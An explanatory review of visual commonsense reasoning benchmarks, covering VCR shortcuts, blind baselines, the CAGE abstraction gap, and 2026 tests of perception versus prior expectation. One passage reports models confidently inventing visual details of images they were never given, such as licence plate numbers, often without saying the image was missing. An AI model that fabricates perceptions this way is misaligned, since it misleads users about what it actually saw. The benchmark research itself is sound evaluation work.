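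With λ at 0.1, the directions have the highest weight. With λ at 0.01, the first candidate does, but it is also a correct answer, so the question would be unfair. Zellers and colleagues had people try 100 questions at each of several values of λ and chose the values at which people scored about 90 per cent, which were 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales.

The program pairs questions with answers so that each answer is used once and the total weight is as high as possible, rather than taking the best candidate for each question. It repeats this until every question has three wrong options. It also renames the people in borrowed answers to suit the new image, which occasionally produces nonsense such as a person kissing themselves.

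The method achieved its main purpose, which was to make the right answer hard to guess from the options alone. When BERT, the language model in KRISP, had only the four options, it chose the right answer 27.6 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. On four other tests, for which people had typically written the wrong answers, it scored between 33.8 and 45.8 per cent, when chance was 20 per cent. But when BERT also had the question, still without the image, it chose the right VCR answer 53.8 per cent of the time and the right rationale 64.1 per cent of the time.

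### What the first scores measured

Zellers and colleagues also built a system, R2C (Recognition to Cognition Networks). It links the words of the question and of each option to regions of the image, relates the option to the question and to other objects, and scores the combination. The table gives the percentage of test questions each system got right.

| System | Answer | Rationale | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
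| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| MLB, the best older model for questions about images | 46.2 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
| BERT without the image (blind baseline) | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

BERT scored twice as high without the images as MLB did with them. This may not mean that knowledge from text matters more than seeing the image, because the two models also represented words differently. MLB used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "order" has the same numbers in a restaurant and a courtroom, while BERT's numbers for a word depend on the rest of the sentence.

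In an appendix, Zellers and colleagues retested the older models with BERT's word representations. These are the scores for getting both choices right on the validation questions, a separate set used during development.

| Model | With GloVe | With BERT |
|---|---|---|
| RevisitedVQA | 13.5 | 36.8 |
| MUTAN | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| BottomUpTopDown | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| MLB | 17.0 | 40.6 |
| R2C | 18.3 | 43.1 |

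With the same word representations, R2C was only 1.3 to 2.5 points better than MLB. Most of the difference between 17.2 and 44.0 in the first table therefore came from BERT rather than R2C's way of relating text to the image. MLB with BERT also did better than BERT alone, which scored 34.8 on these questions, so the images helped the older models.

Removing the visual features from R2C lowered its score from 43.1 to 33.8, while replacing BERT with GloVe lowered it to 18.3. As with KRISP, part of the larger drop reflects BERT's ability to process language rather than its general knowledge. That ability matters a great deal on this test because the rationales average 16 words. GloVe was also trained on text, so replacing BERT did not remove all such training from R2C.

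BERT's score without the images came partly from training on VCR questions. It chose the right answer 53.8 per cent of the time after training on 212,923 questions, but only 39.9 per cent of the time after training on 9,848. Its earlier training was the same in both cases, so the difference of about 14 points came from the extra VCR questions. Some of what it learned may have been common sense about what people in films do, and some may have been quirks of the test.

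The images also mattered least for the rationales, which Zellers and colleagues had hoped would test reasoning. Without visual features, R2C lost 10.7 points on answers but only 4.0 on rationales.

### Shortcuts in the wording

Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, identified a shortcut that lets a model find the right option by matching repeated references to the same people or things. One VCR question is about what person 1 thinks of person 2's dress. Only the right answer mentions both people and the dress, so a model can choose it without seeing the image or knowing anything about dresses.

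The right answer shared the most person and object tags with the question in 67.8 per cent of cases, and the right rationale did in 65.2 per cent. People often repeat the subject of a question when they answer it, while a wrong answer in VCR was written for another question. Matching tags doesn't solve every question, though. In the diner example, three of the four answers mention the person being pointed at, so matching would rule out only the answer about a joke.

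Ye and Kovashka tested whether models used the shortcut by changing the options while trying to preserve their meaning. They replaced person tags in the correct option with pronouns such as "he", and made the wrong options refer to the person in the question. On 16,154 questions, each about one person, the accuracy of four models fell by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points for answers and 4.2 to 6.3 for rationales. R2C's accuracy on answers, for example, fell from 64.5 to 58.5 per cent.

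These losses may overstate how much the shortcut had helped. The changes reversed the shortcut rather than just removing it, so that pronouns now pointed to the right answer. When Ye and Kovashka trained a model on questions altered in this way, it scored 78.8 per cent on the altered questions, compared with 68.5 per cent for the normally trained model on the original ones. A model that relied on matching tags would therefore have lost a useful clue and also followed a misleading one.

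In another experiment, a program hid the single word in each option that most affected a model's choice. Accuracy on answers fell by 14 to 15 points for three models and by 31.5 for the fourth, B2T2, partly because the program had chosen the words using a version of B2T2. The hidden word was most often a reference to a person, but sometimes it was "not" or "yes", and hiding those does change the meaning.

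Shortcuts also make it harder to interpret experiments that add knowledge to a vision system. In *Breaking Shortcuts by Masking for Robust Visual Reasoning*, Ye, Zhang and Kovashka (2021) point out that external knowledge should help a model but does not necessarily improve its reasoning, because the model can learn to find the answers in other ways. A small gain from a knowledge graph may therefore mean that the facts were unhelpful or that the test did not require them.

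*Chimera* (2025), a test based on diagrams, describes a "knowledge-recall shortcut", in which a model answers from remembered facts or commonsense associations instead of interpreting the diagram. The models did worst at recognising what was in the diagrams, and about 5 per cent better on questions about relationships, knowledge and reasoning. If answering those questions depended on first reading the diagram correctly, one would expect the models to do worse on them than on recognition. The four kinds of question may differ in difficulty, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

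### Higher scores and better guesses

Scores on VCR have risen greatly since R2C. According to the test's public leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, a system called OV-Grounding got both choices right 85.0 per cent of the time in July 2024, matching the human score. That human score comes from majority votes among five workers on only 200 questions, so it is uncertain by about plus or minus 5 points. A text-only system reached 40.5 per cent in 2019. OV-Grounding scored so much higher that it very probably used the images for many questions, but the leaderboard doesn't include its score without them.

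*Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports scores with and without the image for three models from the years in between.

| Model | Both right, with image | Both right, without image | Loss on answers | Loss on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-BERT | 54.0 | 38.9 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| UNITER | 57.5 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| VILLA | 59.5 | 43.1 | 14.9 | 7.7 |

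VILLA did as well without the image as R2C did with it. VILLA scored 16.4 points higher than R2C when both had the image and 9.3 points higher when neither did. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from better use of the text, although the two models were not tested under identical conditions.

Li and colleagues also replaced each object tag in the text with a random one, for example turning "table" into "person". If the models had connected these words to the right objects in the image, many of the options should have stopped making sense, but the scores fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

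The rationales were a poor check on whether a model was right for the right reasons. Models that chose the wrong answer still chose the right rationale about three-quarters of the time. Each model was given the correct answer before choosing a rationale, even if its own answer was wrong, so it could select the rationale whose wording matched the correct answer. The leaderboard's organisers warn that the rationales leak information about the right answer, and require systems to choose the answer first.

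Newer models are also good at guessing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models the questions from six widely used tests without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy, and they often didn't mention that anything was missing. On a separate set of questions about absent images, all the tested models confidently described visual details, including the numbers on car licence plates, more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

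A model that keeps 75 per cent of its accuracy without the image may still use the image more than a quarter of the time when it has one. Some of its correct answers without the image are lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that normally scores 80 per cent would keep 31 per cent of that score by choosing at random. A model may also use an image to confirm an answer it could have guessed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the six tests than about how the models work when they have an image.

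Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, the model did better than the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It never received an X-ray, so it must have relied on medical regularities and on patterns in the wording of the questions and options.

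### Written answers and causal chains

Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how well a model could explain an image without a list of options. Hoang and Hasan mention a test in which models picked valid chains of causes from a list with up to 68 per cent accuracy. In their own test, CAGE (Causal Abstraction Gap Evaluation), models had to write the chains themselves. CAGE has 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, with three questions per photograph at each of Pearl's three levels. The main results come from 500 of the photographs.

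Eight open models answered the intervention and counterfactual questions twice. The first time, they wrote an ordinary answer. The second time, they had to begin with a chain such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers and chains from 0 to 10. If T is a model's average score for ordinary answers and C is its average for chains, then:

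abstraction gap = (T − C) / T

A gap of 0 means the chains scored as well as the written answers, and a gap of 1 means the chains scored 0. On counterfactual questions, for example, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for its answers and 1.37 for its chains, a gap of 0.83. The table averages the scores over the two kinds of question.

| Model | Written answers | Chains | Abstraction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
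| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| InternVL2 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| CogVLM2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Hoang and Hasan's summary says that seven models scored 6 to 8 on written answers but below 2.5 on chains. In their detailed figures, however, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2 scored above 2.5 on chains, and LLaVA-CoT's written answers were poor, as well as its chains. Still, all seven models had gaps of at least 0.50.

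LLaVA-NeXT is the exception, and its small gap shows that a model of this kind can do the task. Size does not explain its success, because InternVL2 is the largest of the eight models. LLaVA-RLHF has the same basic architecture but a gap of 0.84, and Hoang and Hasan suspect that its additional training on human feedback suppressed structured output. Of the two newer models they also tested, Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had practically none (−0.006).

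Hoang and Hasan conclude that fluent causal language can hide a lack of structural understanding. But a model might understand the causes and still have trouble with the required format. CogVLM2 followed the format in only 1.6 per cent of cases and wrote ordinary text with no chain in 81.3 per cent. LLaVA-RLHF left 76.4 per cent of its responses blank. A response with no chain gets a very low score, but that score is weak evidence of what the model could infer.

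A simpler task shows how badly format problems can distort a score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), the accuracy of the LLaVA-1.5 model fell from 75.4 to 8.3 per cent when the option labels changed from capital letters in brackets to lowercase ones. The share of its responses that counted as usable answers fell from almost 100 to 10.3 per cent, so most of the usable answers were still correct.

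Hoang and Hasan tested the format objection in several ways. With commas instead of arrows, Qwen-VL-Chat's gap narrowed from 0.50 to 0.40, but MiniGPT-4's grew from 0.70 to 0.99. When the models wrote the ordinary answer first and the chain afterwards, Qwen-VL-Chat's gap shrank to 0.14, while MiniGPT-4's was still 0.54 and mPLUG-Owl2's 0.74. Most of Qwen-VL-Chat's gap therefore depended on the order of the task. The other two models' gaps were more persistent, but a comma-separated list is still a sequence of short phrases, and Hoang and Hasan acknowledge that they cannot fully separate weak reasoning from difficulty with such formats.

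After training on 45,000 examples, Qwen-VL-Chat's chains improved, but MiniGPT-4's score for counterfactual chains fell from 2.05 to 0.54. Hoang and Hasan take this as a sign that training cannot create an ability that a model lacks. However, even a model with no understanding of causes should be able to learn to put arrows between phrases, so the fall could also mean that the training went wrong.

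A good chain would not show that a model had used the photograph either, because the question about the beach already mentions the strong wind and the umbrellas. A reader could write the chain without seeing the photograph. The abstraction gap compares two ways of expressing an explanation, and a model could produce both from the wording of the question.

### What a sound test requires

Blind controls, which test a model without the image, are the minimum, but the result depends on how researchers run them. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A test that seems hard to answer without the image when the model is told to guess may be much easier when the model isn't told the image is missing.

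A model that has not been trained on a particular test will also miss patterns that training would reveal, as the X-ray experiment showed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter check before a test is released. The designers divide the questions into several parts, train a model on the text of all but one part, and measure how well it answers the remaining part without images. Repeating this for each part gives an overall score and an estimate of how guessable each question is, which the designers can use to decide what to do with the most guessable ones.

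Common sense is usually right about ordinary situations, so the answers to questions about them are easy to guess. People usually wear helmets for protection, for example, and carry umbrellas because of rain. Deleting all of these questions would leave a test consisting mostly of exceptions, and a model could do badly on it while giving good explanations of everyday photographs.

Free-form answers avoid the clues in a list of options and the problems with labels. They also suit "why" questions better, since several answers may be reasonable. But someone has to judge them, and a judge who cannot see the image may reward a plausible guess. In Marasović and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted far more of GPT-2's explanations when they could not see the image. Judges therefore need to see the image and know which details a good answer has to fit.

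Altered images let a test keep ordinary questions. Suppose a model is asked "Why is the man holding an umbrella indoors?" about two versions of a photograph, one showing a studio lamp behind him and the other showing water dripping from the ceiling. A blind model that always gives the same response to the same words cannot get both right, so if the test gives credit only for both, guessing a likely answer from the question is not enough. A third version with a different carpet would show whether the model changes its answer for no good reason. The editing has to be careful, because a model might react to traces of the alteration instead of to the water.

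## Where current models fail: evidence, inference or misplaced expectations

Suppose a model receives the photograph of the man under the dripping ceiling and answers that he is holding the umbrella because he is about to go out. It may have missed the water, detected the water without inferring that the man wants to stay dry, or given more weight to the usual reason for carrying an umbrella than to what the photograph shows. Today's models have learned a lot about leaks and umbrellas from text, so giving them more facts would not obviously correct any of these errors.

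### Inferring what an image does not show

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested visual inference in 25 models with 522 questions about 288 images and 234 silent videos. The questions include what a fish would hit if it kept swimming in the same direction, whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and why a man has stopped running after a bus.

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15 per cent survived three rounds of review. Reviewers discarded a question if a sharp close-up of the relevant part of the image would make the answer obvious. They also rejected questions that needed specialist knowledge or calculation, and questions whose answers they did not all agree on. The surviving questions require inference, but they still depend on recognition. For example, a model has to detect which way the fish is facing to work out what it will hit.

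The models answered in their own words. Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with a human answer and a list of required points, and gave credit only if the answer included every point. When models from two other companies marked a sample of the same answers, each pair of markers agreed more than 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | All questions | Images | Videos | Social questions |
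|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra without the image or video | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 |

Gemini 4 Argon is now first on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, with 55.4 per cent. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

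The human score is high partly because reviewers kept only questions with an answer they all accepted. But the 20 people who took the test got 85.7 per cent right even on the 63 questions they reported doubts about.

The blind score of 6.6 per cent suggests that the questions are hard to guess. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered only four of them correctly in all three attempts, and it mostly succeeded on questions with two possible answers, such as whether one boat passed in front of or behind another. However, the model was instructed not to guess in this condition if it lacked information. This probably lowered its score, because a model that always guessed would get about half of the two-answer questions right.

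Social questions were the hardest type for 21 of the 25 models, which averaged 24.4 per cent on them and 34.1 per cent on the rest. Three-quarters of the social questions use videos, and nearly all the models did worse on videos than on images, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference. Some of the official answers are also debatable. When GPT-6 Astra was asked who was paying the least attention in a meeting, it chose a man who was looking at the camera rather than at the speaker. The official answer is a woman looking down, but she might have been taking notes. Guo and colleagues accept that the questions about people's minds measure agreement with the annotators rather than the truth about the people in the pictures.

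### What went wrong in 8,573 answers

Claude Opus 5 also sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models by their main cause, using eleven causes that Guo and colleagues had defined in three groups. "Perception" covers misreading something the image shows, "latent inference" covers missing or misreading something the image only implies, and "reasoning" covers drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

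| Group | Cause | Share of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (53%) | Misidentified an object, person or role | 19.9 |
| | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2 |
| | Misread which way something faces | 12.0 |
| | Took an overlap in the image for alignment in space | 9.1 |
| Latent inference (41%) | Missed the decisive cue | 21.3 |
| | Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9 |
| | Misread a hidden quantity from its visible trace | 7.4 |
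| | Misread an intention, feeling or relationship | 4.4 |
| Reasoning (5%) | Misjudged a line of sight | 2.6 |
| | Worked out the wrong viewpoint | 1.4 |
| | Worked out the wrong consequence | 1.3 |

In the remaining 0.6 per cent of cases, the model gave no definite answer.

One photograph shows horses harnessed to a plough by straight, taut chains. Asked whether the chains were bearing the plough's weight, GPT-6 Astra answered that they were not, because they hung in slack curves. Slack chains do carry no load, so the model applied a correct rule but misread the image. Another image shows a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. Asked what would have to happen for it to move by itself, GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. That is true of almost any robot, but it overlooks that this one would first have to be turned over.

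The robot example also shows why it is hard to say where perception ends. Guo and colleagues count a missed cue as a failure of latent inference, but a model that does not detect the wheels in the air has arguably failed at perception. If all the missed cues counted as perception errors, that category would rise from 53 to about 75 per cent. Some probably should not count, because a model might detect the wheels and not treat them as relevant, just as someone who has never heard of cycle races can describe a number bib without learning anything from it. Claude Opus 5 sorted the errors using the question, the official answer and the model's answer, and it is seldom possible to tell from a short wrong answer whether the model missed the cue or failed to treat it as relevant.

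The perception group, however, includes some errors that go beyond recognition. To judge a woman's role at an ice-cream stand, such as whether she is being served or is next in the queue, a viewer needs to know how queues work. Misidentified objects, people and roles make up 40 per cent of the errors on questions about social roles and norms.

The list of eleven causes doesn't include a lack of knowledge about the world. If a model went wrong because it did not know some custom, Claude Opus 5 had to classify the error as something else, perhaps a misread intention. The figures therefore can't show that the models have all the common sense they need. Missing facts are unlikely to explain most of the errors, because specialist questions were banned. Examples like the plough also suggest this, but nobody has counted the errors that missing knowledge caused.

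### Thinking longer and looking again

Current models can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort the model spends on it. Going from the lowest to the highest setting raised GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by about 3.

The gains were uneven. On questions about what a person or object could reach, GPT-6 Astra scored 22 per cent at both the lowest and the highest setting. On questions about past events, its score rose to 64 per cent, fell to 50 at the next setting and ended at 56. There were only 50 of these questions, each tried once, so the drop of seven correct answers could easily be chance.

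Guo and colleagues also let four models run programs on the images and videos for 388 of the questions, for example to enlarge a detail or extract more frames.

| Model | Single answer (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 | 59.3 |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra was asked why a man in an old film approaches a couple in a theatre. Without tools, it answered that he had noticed the woman watching him through her opera glasses, which is plausible but wrong. With tools, it searched 20 minutes of blurry film for the right few seconds, enlarged them, and found that she had dropped her handkerchief. The model surely knew both times that people return dropped handkerchiefs, but at first it lacked the evidence that she had dropped one.

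When the four models used tools, their combined errors from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and errors about motion or the order of events fell from 83 to 52. This suggests that a good part of what Guo and colleagues call latent inference was a failure to look. However, the tools were not the only difference, because the two Claude models also generated 12 to 14 times as much reasoning when they used them.

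Tools hardly reduced one kind of error, in which the models mistook overlap in the image for alignment in space. This happened 102 times without tools and 101 times with them. Enlarging a photograph gives more detail but does not add depth.

Claude Opus 5 answered one question correctly without tools but incorrectly with them. The question was where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to a bald man below it, if it fell. Without tools, the model answered that it would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position, drew a vertical line down the image and found that the line crossed his head. It mentioned that the bulb might be hanging further back, but dismissed the possibility and concluded that the bulb would hit him. According to the official answer, the bulb had to be behind him because it lit the top of his head but not his face. Measuring the image can't give that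 answer without some knowledge of how light falls.

### Easy questions with visible answers

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* leaves out questions that can be answered by looking closely, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from the same autumn, consists largely of them. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, 316 of them with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

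GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8 per cent. These scores cover text questions as well as image questions. A model sorted the wrong answers from all 18 models by cause and classed 73 per cent as errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23 per cent). A second model sorted the same answers and classed 72 per cent as perception errors. But the two weakest of the 18 models gave about a third of the wrong answers, so these percentages describe weaker models better than the best ones.

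The questions come in groups of four versions that test the same skill, and each model answered every version several times. The results can show whether a model fails at a skill or only on a particular picture. GPT-6 Astra had about an 83 per cent chance of answering all four versions in a group correctly four times each, 16 answers in total. It got 96.8 per cent of single answers right, so if its errors had been scattered at random, that chance would have been about 59 per cent (0.968 to the power of 16). Its errors were therefore concentrated on particular questions.

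Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together had only 11 wrong answers. Something in that one version was probably hard for the models to interpret. A gap in general knowledge is a less likely cause, because all four versions follow the same logic.

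Extra reasoning made little difference to how well models answered questions about images. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's results at low effort and at its highest setting, using a strict measure that requires a model to get all four versions right four times. The table shows the average gain for some types of question.

| Type of question | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
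| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Following restrictions on the answer | 28.5 |
| Spatial relations | 13.1 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Identifying colours | 4.9 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

More effort raised scores by an average of about 23 points across all the mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only about 4 on the visual ones. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.9 to 55.7 per cent on the visual questions, while GPT-6.2 Sol did slightly worse.

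On a larger set of draft questions, people did best on the visual ones, with 84 per cent correct, and worst on the mathematical and symbolic ones, with 76 per cent. The models did worst on the visual questions and best on the mathematical ones.

### Why the two scores do not conflict

Perception can be the largest source of error on both tests of everyday abilities even though GPT-6 Astra gets about 97 per cent on one and 54 per cent on the other, because the figures of 73 and 53 per cent are shares of the wrong answers, not error rates. GPT-6 Astra got only about 3 per cent of its answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam, so even if three-quarters of those were errors of perception, they would affect little more than 2 per cent of its answers.

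The two tests also use nearly opposite kinds of question. Anyone who looks carefully can find the answer to the question about the mugs in the picture, so Guo and colleagues would have discarded it. Their own questions require a step beyond looking carefully, and nearly half of them require searching a video for the right moment.

The questions also differ in how many of the relevant details they mention. The question about the mugs mentions the mugs and the steam, but the question about the robot does not mention its wheels, and the question about the film does not mention a handkerchief. In the last two cases, viewers have to use common sense to think of what might matter before they can check for it. A model might easily answer "Is the robot upside down?" and still not check this when asked why the robot cannot move. Guo and colleagues did not ask the models such direct questions, so this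 explanation is plausible but untested.

### Is perception the bottleneck?

Many researchers now think that perception limits these models more than knowledge or reasoning does. They argue that the models already have a great deal of common sense and that most of their errors come from misreading the image. Kelly and colleagues conclude that reliable models will need stronger visual perception and more robustness to small changes in a question, because extra reasoning alone is not enough.

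Two further tests support parts of this argument. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions whose answers are visible, and three people had answered every question correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, answered only 65.6 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts. On counting questions it scored 27.5 per cent, and no other model did better. Some of the counting is laborious. One question requires finding all 106 rings of a particular colour, and GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models found easy, so the scores do not show how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

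*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) shows how earlier tests could hide weak perception. The researchers replaced each image with a caption written by one model and had another model answer from the caption. This lowered the score by less than 6.35 per cent on three widely used tests, many of whose questions resemble exam problems. The drop was 48 per cent on the paper's own test, VisReason, which includes spotting differences between pictures and reasoning about three-dimensional shapes. A model could therefore do well on the older tests with little more than a rough description of the image.

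The argument is weakest where it moves from what causes errors to what would correct them. If the model misreads an image, correcting the misreading might not fix its answer, because it could still go wrong at the next step. A direct test would be to tell the model that the chains are taut, or that the robot is upside down, and ask the question again.

Earlier experiments of roughly this kind gave mixed results. In *VisualCOMET*, inferences about people's intentions were much better when a person, rather than a program, described the image from a film. But Gemini 3.1 Pro left out many necessary tools that it had recognised, and Gemini 3 Flash needed a simulator as well as accurate object paths to answer questions about hypothetical collisions.

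The share of errors due to perception also depends on what else a test contains. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had failed. Newer models have become very good at the symbolic questions, so perception would make up a growing share of their errors even if their perception were also improving. The argument is convincing for easy questions with visible answers. For questions about reasons and causes, the evidence shows that models often misread the image, but not that correcting the misreading would be enough for them to answer correctly.

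### When common sense gives the wrong answer

Common sense can also cause errors, because it favours what is usual. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, tested this with ContraSense, a collection of images of impossible or very unlikely scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of the scenes, and an image generator turned them into pictures. Five people checked the results and kept 4,698 of about 18,000.

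The scenes break expectations in five ways. An object may be in the wrong place, such as a boat in a bathroom, or have the wrong colour or material, such as a purple lion. It may be an absurd size, or it may defy physics, like a floating piano. Finally, it may be in an impossible state or used for the wrong purpose, such as a burning ice cube or a banana serving as a telephone.

Each image has six multiple-choice questions, with five options each, about the objects' kind, colour, number and relations to each other, whether an object is unusual, and what is strangest about the scene. A model gets an image right only if it answers all six correctly. For comparison, Lin and colleagues made ordinary images in the same way. The table gives the percentage of images each model got right, for several of the eight models.

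| Model | Ordinary scenes | Strange scenes | Strange scenes with misused objects or impossible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1 | 60.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 47.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2 | 36.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0 | 35.9 | 32.7 |

People scored 96.0 per cent on the strange scenes. The models scored 26 to 45 points lower on these scenes than on ordinary ones, with an average drop of 37. Part of this drop may come from differences in the questions. Ordinary scenes contain nothing strange, so for those Lin and colleagues replaced the questions about strangeness with questions about what objects are for, which may be easier.

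Misused objects and impossible states were the hardest category for six of the eight models. Lin and colleagues write that this was true of all eight, but DeepSeek-VL and Llama 3.2 did worse on objects of the wrong size. The scores in this category are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests that it contains only 110 images, too few for small differences to mean much. But GPT-4.1 scored more than 13 points lower here than in any other category, which is harder to attribute to the small sample. These scenes conflict with what the model has learned about an object's purpose or normal state, and that knowledge is often very useful for explaining a photograph.

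The best evidence that expectation was responsible comes from the questions about colour. Lin and colleagues selected questions whose right answers contradict what people would expect, and GPT-4.1 answered only 35.0 per cent of those about colour correctly. It can recognise colours, since it got all six questions right for 86 per cent of the ordinary images and so must have named the colour correctly in at least that many. It scored 71.6 per cent on the selected questions that asked which description captured the strangeness of a scene, so it could apparently often pick out a description of something odd, even though it usually gave the expected answer when asked directly about colour.

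In another experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. On the commonsense questions about ordinary scenes, the models still chose the right option more than 95 per cent of the time on average, but they did far worse on the questions about what was strange in the impossible scenes. A model could therefore get nearly full marks on the ordinary questions without using the image, and a developer who tested it only on those would not find out that it was bad at naming the colours of strange objects.

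### How a strong prior can defeat a clear cue

The newest model in the ContraSense experiments was GPT-4.1, which is several generations old, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current models. But HumanSightBench contains an example of GPT-6 Astra making the same error. The task was to read the text in a jagged speech bubble, which was "cirto". In all three attempts, GPT-6 Astra answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", which is what one would expect in a jagged bubble. Three other models did the same, apart from differences in capitals.

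Bayes' rule shows how this can happen even when the letters are easy to read. In an invented example, only one bubble in 1,000 contains the misspelling "cirto" instead of the real word "Grito", and the image encoder passes on shapes that look like "cirto". The probability of such shapes is 0.95 if the bubble contains "cirto" and 0.02 if it contains "Grito", since untidy lettering can make one look like the other.

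| Text in the bubble | Prior | Likelihood of the shapes | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cirto | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 | about 0.05 |
| Grito | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.01998 | about 0.95 |

The shapes are more than 47 times as likely if the bubble contains "cirto" as they are if it contains "Grito". This is a clear cue, but the prior odds against the misspelling are 999 to 1, so a model that follows the rule exactly would still answer "Grito" with 95 per cent confidence. That answer would usually be right, because most bubbles like this one contain the real word.

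Either of two changes would correct the answer. If a closer look at the letters lowered the second likelihood from 0.02 to 0.0001, the probability of "cirto" would rise to about 0.90. Alternatively, the model could take the request to extract the text as evidence that the spelling might be unusual, and raise its prior for "cirto" to 0.1. The probability would then be about 0.84 without any improvement in perception.

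Errors of perception and misplaced expectations are harder to separate than they seem, because a strong prior determines the answer only when the evidence from the image is too weak to overcome it. The same answer could reasonably be called a misread word or a failure to set expectation aside. The calculation shows how expectation could produce "Grito", but not that GPT-6 Astra weighs evidence in this way.

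Kelly and colleagues give some idea of how common such errors are in current models. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, a model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. These errors occurred in less than 1 per cent of all attempts, but most of the questions were not designed to contradict expectations, so the rate would probably be higher on images like those in ContraSense. People make such errors too. When Kelly and colleagues tested a draft question about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.
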